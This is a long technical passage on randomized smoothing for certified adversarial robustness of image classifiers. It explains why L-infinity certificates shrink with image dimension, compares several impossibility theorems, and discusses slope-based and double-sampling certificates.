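1. Put the input x at the origin and let S be the sum of the noise over all coordinates. S is symmetric around zero. Its variance is dσ², because the variances of independent variables add up.
2. Let f return A if the coordinates of a noisy copy add up to at most s₁, B if they add up to at least s₂, and another class in between. Choose s₁ and s₂ so that S is at most s₁ with probability p_A and at least s₂ with probability p_B.
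3. Shift every coordinate by ε, which moves the sum by dε. By symmetry, A and B tie when dε is halfway between s₁ and s₂. Beyond that point B wins, so no certificate can exceed an L-infinity radius of (s₁ + s₂)/(2d).
4. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random variable strays far from its mean. It gives P(|S| ≥ s) ≤ dσ²/s², and by symmetry half of this probability lies on each side. Hence s₁ is at most σ√(d/(2(1 − p_A))) and s₂ is at most σ√(d/(2p_B)).

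Substituting these two values into the third step gives

R∞ ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

As with Gaussian noise, the shifts add up across coordinates while much of the noise cancels, so a shift of a few multiples of σ/√d per coordinate is detectable. For other Lp norms with p > 2, the same bound holds with d^(1/2 − 1/p) in place of √d.

Chebyshev's inequality has to allow for very heavy tails, so it is wasteful when p_A is close to 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper bound for generalized Gaussian noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to e^(−(|z|/b)^q) with q of at least 1. Here b sets the width and q the shape. Laplace noise has q = 1 and Gaussian noise q = 2, and as q grows the noise becomes uniform. They keep the same classifier but replace Chebyshev's inequality with a Chernoff bound, which uses the average of e^(tS) and shows that large sums are exponentially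 rare. The result is

R∞ ≤ (2σ/√d) · (√ln(1/(1 − p_A)) + √ln(1/p_B)).

The bound requires p_B and 1 − p_A to be larger than e^(−d/4), which is e^(−768) for CIFAR-10, so the requirement excludes no cases of practical interest.

### How much another shape could gain

A 224 × 224 photograph has d = 150,528, so √d ≈ 388. In this example, the noise has σ = 0.5, with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01.

- Gaussian noise certifies an L-infinity radius of 0.5 × 2.33/388 ≈ 0.0030, or about 0.8/255.
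- The general bound is 0.5 × 20/(2.83 × 388) ≈ 0.0091, or about 2.3/255.
- The bound for generalized Gaussians is 2 × 0.5 × 4.29/388 ≈ 0.0111, or about 2.8/255.

So even the best independent noise could not certify more than about three times the Gaussian radius at this noise level and confidence, which is still below the benchmark radius of 8/255. In this example the general bound is stricter than the bound for generalized Gaussians, but the reverse is true once p_A exceeds about 0.994.

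The ratio of each bound to the Gaussian certificate depends only on the class probabilities. The table lists this ratio for p_B = 1 − p_A. The last row uses the highest value of p_A that 100,000 samples can establish.

| p_A | General bound ÷ Gaussian radius | Generalized Gaussian bound ÷ Gaussian radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.999 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
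| 0.99993 | 22 | 3.2 |

Since neither d nor σ affects these ratios, another shape could improve the L-infinity radius by at most a constant factor, however large the image is. A factor of three would matter in practice, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, but familiar kinds of noise can barely improve the radius at all. By the central limit theorem, the sum of 150,528 independent Laplace or uniform variables is almost exactly Gaussian, so s₁ is almost exactly σ√d · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The third step of the proof then limits the radius to about 0.8/255, which Gaussian noise already certifies. To get near the general bound, the noise would need values so rare and so large that even a sum of 150,528 terms was not close to Gaussian.

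### Uniform noise in a cube and in an L1 ball

For some shapes the limit is much lower. Suppose the noise is uniform in a cube, between −b and b in each coordinate, and the adversary shifts every coordinate by ε. The old and new cubes share a fraction (1 − ε/(2b))^d of their volume. If this is less than half, f can return A on the part that belongs only to the old cube and B on the part that belongs only to the new one. Each class then has a majority at its own end of the shift, so the prediction changes. Kumar and colleagues conclude that

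R∞ < 2b/d = 2√3σ/d,

whatever the class probabilities are. The divisor is now d instead of √d. For the photograph with σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.003/255. Keeping the L-infinity radius fixed as images grow would require σ to grow in proportion to d, far beyond the range of pixel values.

Kumar and colleagues derive a similar limit for noise that is uniform in an L1 ball of radius b. If the adversary shifts only one coordinate, by ε, the overlap of the original and shifted balls fits inside an L1 ball of radius b − ε/2. The certified radius is therefore below 2b/d in every Lp norm. They call this bound stronger than the one for the cube, but b has a different meaning in the two cases. In an L1 ball, the absolute values of the coordinates sum to at most b, so each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of only about √2·b/d. The bound is therefore about 1.4σ and does not shrink as the dimension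 grows. For the photograph, it would allow a radius of 180/255.

The argument about the sum of the coordinates gives a far better limit for the L1 ball. It uses independence only to compute the variance of S, which is also dσ² when the coordinates are uncorrelated, as they are in an L1 ball. The bound of 2.3/255 therefore applies to this noise too.

Unequal noise levels do not avoid the limit either. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) extends many smoothing methods to a different σ for each coordinate, so that the most important parts of an image can receive less noise. The smallest σ then determines the certified radius. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the variance of S is the sum of the individual variances, so the general bound holds with the root mean square of the noise levels in place of σ.

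Yang and colleagues proved a limit with the same dependence on d for all noise distributions. This includes distributions that vary with the input, which Kumar and colleagues hoped would do better.

### Noise shape and accuracy on CIFAR-10

The bounds depend on p_A, so a noise shape that disturbed the network much less than Gaussian noise with the same σ could raise p_A enough to make up for the loss in high dimension. Kumar and colleagues tested this with generalized Gaussian noise of various shapes. They retrained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for every combination of shape and noise level, and certified 500 test images with 100,000 samples each.

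For a given σ, the shape had almost no effect on p_A for the median image. They also matched the shape to the norm by setting q equal to p, as Laplace noise does for L1 and Gaussian noise for L2. For p > 2, the upper bounds showed that this could improve on the Gaussian certificate by at most a constant factor. They had no certificates for these kinds of noise, so the experiment limits the possible gain but doesn't show that there is one.

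Their result is hard to reconcile with the finding of Yang and colleagues that convolutional networks learn much better under uniform noise. The noise levels may explain some of the difference. The networks of Kumar and colleagues could not certify the median image at σ = 1.00, so their comparison covers only σ up to 0.50, while certifying large L1 radii with uniform noise requires much higher levels. Neither paper settles whether networks learn better under uniform noise. For the L-infinity norm the answer hardly matters, because the limit for uniform noise in a cube holds even if p_A is 1.

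Kumar and colleagues also tested how image size affects the Gaussian certificate. They shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels, added noise, and enlarged them again by repeating pixels, so that every network had the same number of parameters. At σ = 0.12, the higher-resolution images had larger certified radii even for p > 2, because the network tolerated the same noise so much better that the rise in p_A outweighed the loss from the conversion.

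This advantage largely disappeared in a comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, which has larger images and a harder task. In the 2019 results for σ = 0.25, the median L2 radius is about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The corresponding L-infinity radius falls from 1.8/255 to 0.3/255, a factor of almost six, while √d alone would produce a factor of seven.

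## Limits that hold for every noise distribution

Kumar and colleagues proved their limit for noise that is independent across coordinates, which left open the possibility that dependent noise could avoid it. In 2020, Blum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues separately dropped the independence assumption and derived the same factor √d with different proofs. Wu and others proved a related limit for the L2 norm in 2021. In the formulas, η is the noise added to the image and ε is the radius that a defender wants to certify.

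### Noise that protects every classifier

The Gaussian certificate holds for any base classifier f, and Blum and colleagues require the same of other noise distributions. For a fixed radius ε and score gap γ, the smoothed classifier must keep its prediction under every perturbation of Lp norm at most ε, at every input where p_A − p_B exceeds γ, whatever f is.

If noise η meets this standard, the total variation distance between the distributions of η and η + δ is at most γ for every allowed perturbation δ, so shifting the noise by δ barely changes its distribution. The proof constructs a classifier that fails whenever the distance is larger.

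Suppose an allowed perturbation lowers the probability of some set S of noisy images from 0.8 to 0.2. Let f return A with probability 0.9 on S and 0.4 elsewhere, and B the rest of the time. At the clean image, A has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so the score gap is 0.6. After the perturbation, A has probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, a tie, which B wins if ties go to B. The construction works for any set, with suitable probabilities in place of 0.9 and 0.4, and the score gap always equals the drop in the set's probability. So if that drop can exceed γ, the noise fails to protect some classifier with a gap above γ.

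A total variation distance of at most γ/2 protects every classifier, because class A then loses at most half of the gap and class B gains at most half. Total variation distance therefore determines which noise distributions work, up to a factor of two.

### From a single number to a whole image

Suppose first that the input is a single number, which the adversary may move by ε. If the noise is much smaller than ε, it rarely reaches as far as ε/2. The clean noisy copies then land near 0 and the shifted ones near ε, and a classifier can easily tell them apart. By Chebyshev's inequality, |η| reaches ε/2 with probability at most 4E[η²]/ε². The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − 8E[η²]/ε², and keeping it at or below γ requires

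E[η²] ≥ ε²(1 − γ)/8.

For ε = 8 intensity levels and γ = 0.5, the noise needs a root mean square of at least 2 levels.

When γ is small, the noise has to be much wider than ε, and Chebyshev's inequality doesn't capture this. Blum and colleagues therefore prove that no interval of length ε can contain more than a share γ of the noise. Divide the number line into intervals of length ε. Shifting the noise by ε moves the contents of each interval into the next one. Intervals far from zero are practically empty, and between an empty interval and the fullest one, the increases from each interval to the next add up to at most the total variation distance. With γ = 0.1, the noise must therefore spread over at least ten intervals. This gives E|η| ≥ ε(1 − γ)²/(8γ). To cover both cases with one formula, they use the slightly weaker bound

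E[η²] ≥ ε²(1 − γ)/(200γ²).

An L-infinity adversary can change every value in an image by +ε or −ε, a perturbation with L2 length ε√d. The noise along this direction is again a single random number, so the one-dimensional bound applies with ε√d in place of ε. For a 224 × 224 photograph and ε = 8, the perturbation is 3,104 levels long. At γ = 0.5, the noise along its direction must have a root mean square of at least 310 levels.

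Large noise in one direction would be affordable, but the corners point in many perpendicular directions. With four coordinates, the sign patterns (+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (+, −, −, +) are all perpendicular, because any two of them agree in two places and differ in two. Each pattern v of length four gives two patterns of length eight, (v, v) and (v, −v), and repeating this step gives d perpendicular patterns whenever d is a power of two. For other values of d, one uses the largest power of two below d and leaves the remaining coordinates unchanged, which still gives more than d/2 directions. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its squared components along these directions. The result, for every p of at least 2, is

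E‖η‖² ≥ ε² · d^(2 − 2/p) · (1 − γ)/(800γ²),

where ‖η‖ is the L2 length of the noise. The average of E[ηᵢ²] over the coordinates therefore has to grow like d^(1 − 2/p). This is constant for the L2 norm, √d for p = 4 and d itself for the L-infinity norm.

Concentrating the noise in a few unimportant coordinates does not help much. The noise left after removing the noisiest coordinate must satisfy the same condition in d − 1 dimensions, because the adversary can leave that coordinate unchanged. Blum and colleagues repeat this step to show that at least 99% of the coordinates need noise whose mean square grows like d^(1 − 2/p).

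Noise drawn independently from the same distribution in every coordinate must be "heavy-tailed" only if that distribution stays fixed as d grows. Heavy-tailed means that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. Their claim that such noise must be heavy-tailed is misleading, because their inequality has to hold at only one value, which may depend on d, and sufficiently wide Gaussian noise satisfies it.

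### How much noise the theorem requires

For an L-infinity radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and γ = 0.5, the bound on the mean square per coordinate is

64 · d · 0.5/(800 · 0.25) = 0.16d.

The root mean square of the noise must therefore be at least about 155 levels for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph and 22 for a CIFAR-10 image. The bound for 99% of the coordinates is a tenth of this, about 15 and 2 levels.

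Gaussian noise needs a σ 30 times the lower bound on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A gap of 0.5 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.67σ, since in the worst case p_A = 0.75 and p_B = 0.25. Covering the corners of the cube takes an L2 radius of 3,104 levels on ImageNet, so σ must be about 4,600. On CIFAR-10 it must be about 660. The theorem shows how the noise must grow with d, but its constant is loose, and Blum and colleagues note that they did not try to optimize it.

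Two small changes to the proof make the bound much tighter. For γ above 0.2, the bound from Chebyshev's inequality is stronger than the combined formula. One can also average over all 2^d corners instead of picking perpendicular ones. The cross terms cancel in this average, so no directions are lost when d is not a power of two. At γ = 0.5, the bound becomes

E‖η‖² ≥ ε²d²/16,

which requires 776 levels on ImageNet and 111 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the bounds for the photograph at several score gaps, in intensity levels.

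| Score gap γ | Published bound | With the two changes | Gaussian noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,040 | 3,140 | 24,700 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 776 | 4,600 |
| 0.9 | 39 | 347 | 1,890 |
| 0.98 | 16 | 155 | 1,330 |

Any distribution that protects every classifier at these gaps therefore needs at least about a ninth of the noise that the Gaussian needs. This supports the conclusion of Blum and colleagues that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is "almost an optimal random smoothing approach" for the L-infinity norm.

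Blum and colleagues also calculate how much noise is needed when it is drawn uniformly from a cube. To certify radius 8 at a gap of 0.5, the original and shifted cubes must share at least 75% of their volume, which requires a standard deviation of about 1.2 million levels on ImageNet. The cube's standard deviation exceeds the lower bound by a factor that grows like √d, while the Gaussian's exceeds it by a constant factor.

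### Does the noise drown the image?

A root mean square of 155 levels corresponds to σ ≈ 0.61 on the 0-to-1 scale. The 2019 experiments showed that ImageNet classifiers can still classify images with this much noise, although it is a lot. The published constant therefore does not rule out useful certificates at radius 8/255. The improved bound of 776 levels corresponds to σ ≈ 3.0, three times the highest noise level usually used for ImageNet.

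Blum and colleagues argue instead from how the necessary noise grows with d. Pixel values stay between 0 and 255, so in high enough dimension the noise "will eventually dominate the useful information in the images". This need not happen if the useful information grows too. In the resolution argument of Cohen and colleagues, an image with twice the width and height tolerates twice the noise. Doubling both sides quadruples d, so the tolerated noise grows in proportion to √d, the same rate as the necessary noise.

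Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against L-infinity radius were similar for all three sizes. This supports a radius proportional to σ/√d, as they conclude, but it also means that doubling the noise did little harm once the image had four times as many pixels. The argument that noise overwhelms the image therefore works only where extra pixels do little to help the classifier tolerate noise.

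In a second experiment, they tried to maximize certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a small L-infinity radius of 2/255. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with σ = 0.12 and the TRADES loss, which penalizes the network when an attack on a noisy copy of an image changes its output. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 62.6% and a clean accuracy of 78.8%. The best comparable classifier of Salman and colleagues, also trained without extra data, had a certified accuracy of 60.8% and a clean accuracy of 82.1%. The best deterministic method in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 54.0%.

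They considered 62.6% too low for security-critical uses and suggested at least 70%. But at σ = 0.12, certifying a radius of 2/255 requires a top-class probability of at least 0.9998, close to the highest that 100,000 samples can establish. The experiment is evidence of how hard the task is in practice, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns the worst possible base classifier rather than a trained one.

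### Useful smoothing

The theorem of Blum and colleagues limits only robustness. Sufficiently wide noise always achieves robustness, but it also makes the smoothed classifier nearly constant. Yang and colleagues therefore also require the smoothed images to remain distinguishable. They work with two classes and call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions.

- Robustness: if two inputs are less than ε apart, any set of noisy images with a probability of at least ½ + s at one input has a probability of at least ½ at the other.
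- Accuracy: if two inputs are at least 1 apart, the probability of some set of noisy images differs by at least ℓ between them.

In the first condition, the set represents the region where f returns the predicted class, and s is the margin above one half. The second condition is meant to be weak. If it failed for every fixed ℓ, no statistical test could reliably distinguish the two smoothed images in high dimension. The scheme may use a different noise distribution at every input, so the limit also applies when the noise level depends on the image.

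Yang and colleagues prove that if s/ℓ is below a certain constant, the radius of any useful scheme is at most

ε ≤ K · (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/C₂,

where K is another constant and C₂ depends only on the norm. For the Lp norm, C₂ grows at least like d^(1/2 − 1/p) if p is above 2, and it is at least a positive constant otherwise. Hence

ε = O(min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))).

For the L-infinity norm, the bound scales as 1/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves this dependence on d. For the L1 and L2 norms, the bound is a constant, so the radius cannot grow with the dimension. Yang and colleagues point out that the L1 radii they could certify on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were of the same order, although ImageNet images are much larger.

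### Embedding a norm into a space of distributions

The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and measures the distance between distributions by total variation. The robustness condition implies that inputs less than ε apart map to distributions at most 2s apart. The accuracy condition implies that inputs at least 1 apart map to distributions at least ℓ apart. A useful scheme is therefore an embedding, a map that roughly preserves distances. The distortion of an embedding is the largest factor by which it stretches any distance, divided by the smallest.

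A quantity called cotype limits how small this distortion can be. Take several vectors, give each a random sign and add them up. The cotype constant C₂ is the smallest number for which

average length of the sum ≥ (1/C₂) · √(sum of the squared lengths)

always holds. Consider d vectors that each change one coordinate by 1. Whatever the signs, their sum is a corner of the cube, with L-infinity norm 1. The square root on the right is √d, so C₂ is at least √d for the L-infinity norm. For the L2 norm the sum has length √d, and C₂ is only √2, whatever the dimension. For total variation distance, C₂ is bounded by a constant, however many dimensions the distributions have.

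An embedding of the L-infinity norm therefore has to distort distances by a factor of order √d. Roughly, the accuracy condition makes a change of 1 in any single coordinate detectable. Together, d such changes, one in each coordinate, have an effect at least about √d times as large, but the combined change still has an L-infinity norm of 1. Robustness requires the combined effect to be small, so the change has to shrink by a factor of √d.

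This reasoning assumes a linear map, but smoothing need not be linear. Yang and colleagues use theorems by Andoni, Krauthgamer and Razenshteyn to convert any useful scheme into a linear embedding, then apply the cotype argument to that embedding.

### Two restrictive conditions

The conversion to a linear embedding requires s/ℓ to be at most 1/162. Since ℓ cannot exceed 1, the margin s can be at most 0.006, which corresponds to a top-class probability of 0.506. The theorem therefore rules out schemes that guarantee a large radius to every prediction above a threshold this low, but not a scheme that guarantees one only to predictions with a probability of 0.99. Yang and colleagues write in summary that no smoothing technique can certify nontrivial accuracy at larger radii from the class probability alone, which is broader than what they prove. Their theorem also gives no value for K, so one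 cannot compute a limit for a particular image size.

The accuracy condition is also stronger than it looks for the L-infinity norm. Two images are at distance 1 if a single colour value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The condition requires such images to remain distinguishable after smoothing, although no photograph classifier needs to tell them apart.

Gaussian noise that grows with the image violates this condition. Scaling σ from 0.5 on a 32 × 32 image to 3.5 on a 224 × 224 image keeps the certified L-infinity radius the same. But for two images that differ by 1 in one colour value, the total variation distance between their noisy versions falls from 0.68 to 0.11, and it approaches zero as images get larger. An all-black and an all-white photograph remain almost perfectly distinguishable because they are 388 apart in L2 distance. If the accuracy condition covered only pairs that differ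 across much of the picture, this Gaussian scheme would satisfy both conditions with a radius that does not shrink with d. Whether the scheme is useful in practice depends on how much noise can be added to large photographs before they can no longer be classified accurately.

### A 1/√d bound for the L2 norm

The bound of Wu and others seems to contradict the Gaussian certificate, whose L2 radius does not depend on d. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate it for any continuous noise whose density q satisfies q(z) = q(−z), so that every noise vector is as likely as its opposite. (Their method is unrelated to the one of the same name by Sun and colleagues.) The certified L2 radius is below

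(5/√d) · ρ,

where ρ is the radius of a ball around x that contains a share p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of the noisy copies.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) describes part of the same work as covering spherically symmetric noise, a much narrower class. A short argument gives the L2 bound assuming only that q(z) = q(−z).

1. Choose a direction at random. In high dimension it is almost perpendicular to any given noise vector. If the vector has length at most ρ, its component along the direction exceeds 5ρ/√d with probability below 5·10⁻⁷.
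2. Averaging over the noise, there must be at least one direction along which a share p_A of the noisy copies lies no further than 5ρ/√d from x.
3. Let f return A for all points up to that distance in this direction, and B beyond it. The probability of A at x is then at least p_A.
4. Shift x by 5ρ/√d in the same direction, which puts it exactly on the boundary. By symmetry, half of the noisy copies now fall on each side, so A and B tie.

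For Gaussian noise, almost every noise vector has a length close to σ√d, so ρ is about σ√d. The factor √d then cancels, and the bound is about 5σ. For the 224 × 224 photograph with p_A = 0.99, the bound is 5.02σ and the certified radius is 2.33σ. The bound applies only up to p_A = 1 − 5·10⁻⁷, where the certified radius is 4.89σ, so the radius stays below the bound throughout this range.

The bound shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Xia and colleagues present it as a curse of dimensionality for L2 certificates, and their graph of it sets σ = 1/√d. For the photograph, that is a standard deviation of two thirds of an intensity level. With a constant σ per pixel, as in all the usual experiments, the bound does not shrink as images grow.

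The same argument with a random corner of the cube instead of a random direction gives an L-infinity limit. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums with random signs, replaces the 5 with 5.4. A step of L2 length 5.4ρ/√d towards a corner has an L-infinity norm of 5.4ρ/d, so a radius of 8 levels on the photograph requires ρ/√d to be at least about 576 levels. This holds for every p_A up to 1 − 5·10⁻⁷, including the very confident predictions for which Blum and colleagues' bound becomes weak. The remaining loophole is noise that is usually small and occasionally enormous, for which ρ can be much larger than the typical length.

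### How the results compare

Yang and colleagues regard the result of Blum and colleagues as only indirect evidence, because large noise does not by itself limit robust classification. Blum and colleagues reply, in effect, that their bound is more precise because it shows how the radius depends on the size of the noise and on the score gap. They found it unclear how the result of Yang and colleagues depends on anything but the dimension. Both criticisms seem fair. Both groups also observe that Kumar and colleagues covered only certain kinds of noise.

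| | Blum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wu and others, as restated by Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Any distribution, the same at every input | Any distribution, free to vary with the input | Continuous, with q(z) = q(−z) |
| Norm | Lp with p ≥ 2 | Any norm | L2 |
| Confidence | Any score gap | Top-class probability up to 0.506 | p_A up to 1 − 5·10⁻⁷ |
| What must stay distinguishable | Nothing | All inputs at distance 1 | Nothing |
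| What it limits | Size of the noise | Radius | Radius relative to the length of the noise |
| Explicit constants | Yes | No | Yes |

Together, these results make it unlikely that a different noise distribution could replace the Gaussian for L-infinity perturbations. In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported L-infinity results using the radius formulas of Yang and colleagues, and they still attributed the small radii to these theoretical limits. The theorems do not model images or networks, so they do not show that photographs must become unrecognizable under the noise that a radius of 8/255 requires.

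### Why a small certificate is not an attack

The proof of each theorem constructs a base classifier that fails with the given noise. An attacker has to change the vote of a network that is already fixed, so the theorems do not produce an adversarial example for any trained network.

Ettedgui and colleagues argue that the limits are "merely a byproduct of current certification methods". They distinguish the perfect certificate from the usual one. For the majority class at x, the perfect certificate is the lowest probability that f gives the class under noise after any allowed perturbation. The usual certificate is the lowest such probability over all classifiers that give the class the same probability as f does under noise at x. It is never higher than the perfect certificate, and in high dimension it can be far lower.

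Suppose a classifier f returns A for every input and is smoothed with uniform noise in an L2 ball. A perfect certificate would guarantee A a probability of 1 under any perturbation. But samples around x show only that f returns A inside the ball, so the usual certificate is computed as if f returned B everywhere else. On CIFAR-10, where the input dimension d is 3,072, shifting the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves an overlap of only about 0.6% of its volume, so the usual certificate guarantees A a probability of only about 0.006. If the shift stays at a tenth of the radius, this guarantee approaches zero as d grows.

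The gap between the two certificates also appears in trained networks. Ettedgui and colleagues examined three CIFAR-10 models that Yang and colleagues had trained with uniform noise, and enlarged the radius of the noise ball by 0.05. If the usual certificate were exact at an image, this would lower the probability of the predicted class, but the probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. At those images, the network is more robust than the usual certificate can prove. The gap matters for Gaussian smoothing as well. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to narrow the difference between certified robustness and the robustness that attacks measure, using a radius based on how fast the classifier's output can change near the input.

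## Certificates that use more information about the classifier or the data

The limits in high dimension rely on contrived classifiers that have the same top-class probability p_A as the real one. A certificate that rules some of them out can give a larger radius for the same smoothed classifier. It can do this by using more measurements of the base classifier f than p_A alone, or by restricting the input to f so that fewer of the adversary's changes reach it. Some systems also discard some of the noisy copies before counting votes.

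### The slope of the smoothed probability

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the measured gradient of the smoothed probability of A at x. The gradient's length s is the rate at which this probability rises in the steepest direction. Among all classifiers with a given p_A, a half-space has the largest possible s, φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ. If the measured s is smaller, f is not a half-space, and the certificate no longer has to allow for one.

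A generalization of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Chernoff and Scheffé published in 1952, gives the worst classifier that remains. Let u be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of the attack, in units of σ from x. If only p_A is known, the worst classifier returns A wherever the density ratio between the shifted and the original noise is below a constant. If the slope is known too, it returns A wherever the ratio is below a straight line in u. The ratio is an exponential function of u, and an exponential curve can lie below a straight line only on a single interval. So A now occupies a slab between two parallel planes, at u = w₁ and u = w₂. The certified L2 radius R follows from three equations:

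Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A,

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σs,

Φ(w₁ − R/σ) − Φ(w₂ − R/σ) = ½.

The first two equations give the positions of the planes, and the third gives the shift at which A loses its majority. The printed version reverses the sign of the second equation. The table gives R as a multiple of σ.

| p_A | Slope unknown | Slope half the maximum | Slope zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
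| 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.43 | 2.58 |

The slope helps most when the classifier is unsure. At p_A = 0.99, even a slope of zero adds only 11%.

For the one-dimensional classifier that returns −1 on an interval around zero, the certified radius at zero was only 0.01, although the true radius is infinite. The slope at zero is zero by symmetry, and using this fact raises the certified radius to about 0.14. The slope alone doesn't show whether the probability of +1 rises or falls away from zero, so the certificate still has to assume that it falls.

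A large slope can also help by lengthening the certified region in some directions. If the slope equals the maximum, f must be a half-space classifier, and the certified region is the whole half-space containing the input. For a classifier that compares a single colour value with a threshold, the L-infinity radius would then equal the L2 radius, with no division by √d.

In principle, one could also measure curvature and all higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed probability at a single point determine it everywhere, so knowing them all would give the exact region in which A keeps a majority. They correctly conclude that the limits for certificates based on p_A cannot extend to certificates that use derivatives. Even so, a certificate that uses derivatives can give a large radius only if the smoothed classifier is robust that far out.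 The full set of derivatives is also enormous, with 4.7 million distinct second derivatives alone for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Measuring the slope by sampling

The network returns only labels, so the gradient has to be estimated from the votes. It equals the average, over all noise vectors ε, of a term that is ε/σ² when f returns A and zero otherwise. Each sample gives a very noisy estimate of all d components of the gradient. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, a useful estimate requires ten billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and almost a trillion for an ImageNet image.

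The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which can be estimated with a number of samples that grows with √d instead of d. The estimator splits the samples into two halves, averages each half, and takes the dot product of the two averages. This dot product estimates the squared length because the errors in the two halves are independent, so their products cancel on average.

This is still too imprecise for confident predictions. With the 200,000 samples they used on CIFAR-10 and α = 0.001, their formula gives a margin of error of about 0.0011 for (σs)². At p_A = 0.8 this quantity can be as large as 0.078, so the measurement is informative. At p_A = 0.99 it cannot exceed 0.0007, which is below the margin of error, so the measurement adds nothing. The images with the largest radii gain the least in theory, and sampling error removes that gain.

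An L-infinity adversary who moves every coordinate by r against the sign of its slope lowers the probability at a rate given by the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum is much harder to estimate, and the required number of samples again grows with d. On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues used four million samples per image and slightly improved certified L-infinity accuracy. The same precision for a 224 × 224 photograph would take about 200 million samples, or 60 hours on one graphics card at the 2019 speed.

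They found only a marginal gain for the L2 norm using the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. The gains were significant for the L1 norm and for L2 perturbations restricted to the red channel, but their L1 results remained below those obtained with uniform noise. On ImageNet, the L2 gain was small even with 1.25 million samples.

*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the best possible certificate from p_A and the gradient. The improvements are relatively modest, which confirms that a better derivation from the same information could not make the L2 gain much larger. The paper calls this "a meaningful negative result" for further work on higher derivatives.

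### A second noise distribution

A different measurement could improve the certificate much more. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Linyi Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) run f on copies of the input with noise drawn from two distributions. The first is the smoothing noise, which defines the smoothed classifier as usual. The second is used only to gather information about f, so it doesn't affect predictions. The certificate then has to hold only for classifiers that return A with the same probability as f under both distributions.

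In the most useful version, the second distribution is the smoothing noise restricted to vectors of length at most T. If f returns A under all such noise, it returns A throughout the ball of radius T around x. This rules out the usual worst case, a half-space whose boundary is close to x.

Their main theorem assumes what they call concentration. Within the ball that contains a fixed share of Gaussian noise, f must return the correct class everywhere, except on a set of probability zero. The theorem then guarantees an L2 radius of at least

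R ≥ 0.02σ√d

for sufficiently large d. Dividing by √d gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ, which does not shrink as images grow. The constants in the proof require d to be at least 40,000 if the ball contains half of the noise, so it covers a 224 × 224 photograph but not a CIFAR-10 image.

The smoothing noise in this theorem is not Gaussian. Its density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) · e^(−‖ε‖²/(2σ′²)), with σ′ = σ√(d/(d − 2k)),

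and k lies just below d/2. (This is the noise with which Zhang and colleagues moved some of the probability towards the centre. It is also called a generalized Gaussian, but differs from the family of that name that Kumar and colleagues studied.) The root-mean-square length is still σ√d, but individual lengths vary widely. For k = d/2 − 4, the value used on ImageNet, 80% of the vectors have lengths between 0.66 and 1.29 times σ√d. For Gaussian noise on a photograph, 80% fall within a quarter of a percent of σ√d.

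A short calculation shows why the lengths matter.

1. Suppose that f returns A inside a ball of radius T ≈ σ√d and B everywhere outside.
2. Shift x by a distance r. A noise vector of length L is almost perpendicular to the shift, so the noisy copy now lies at distance √(L² + r²) from the centre of the ball.
3. The copy stays in the ball if L² + r² is at most T².
4. With k = d/2 − 4, half of the vectors have L below 0.958σ√d. Class A therefore keeps its majority until r reaches about 0.29σ√d.

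For σ = 0.5 on a photograph, this would be an L-infinity radius of 36/255, far above the benchmark of 8/255. But with the theorem's actual constant, the radius is 2.6/255.

With Gaussian noise, almost every L is close to T, so a much shorter shift pushes most copies out of the ball. Linyi Li and colleagues prove that when A fills exactly such a ball, no certificate can reach a radius proportional to √d under Gaussian smoothing, because the smoothed classifier itself changes its prediction at a shorter distance. Even so, the usual certificate certifies only a small part of the classifier's robustness. If the ball contains 60% of the Gaussian noise around a photograph, the true L2 radius is about 12σ, but the certified radius is 0.25σ.

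### Whether real networks satisfy the condition

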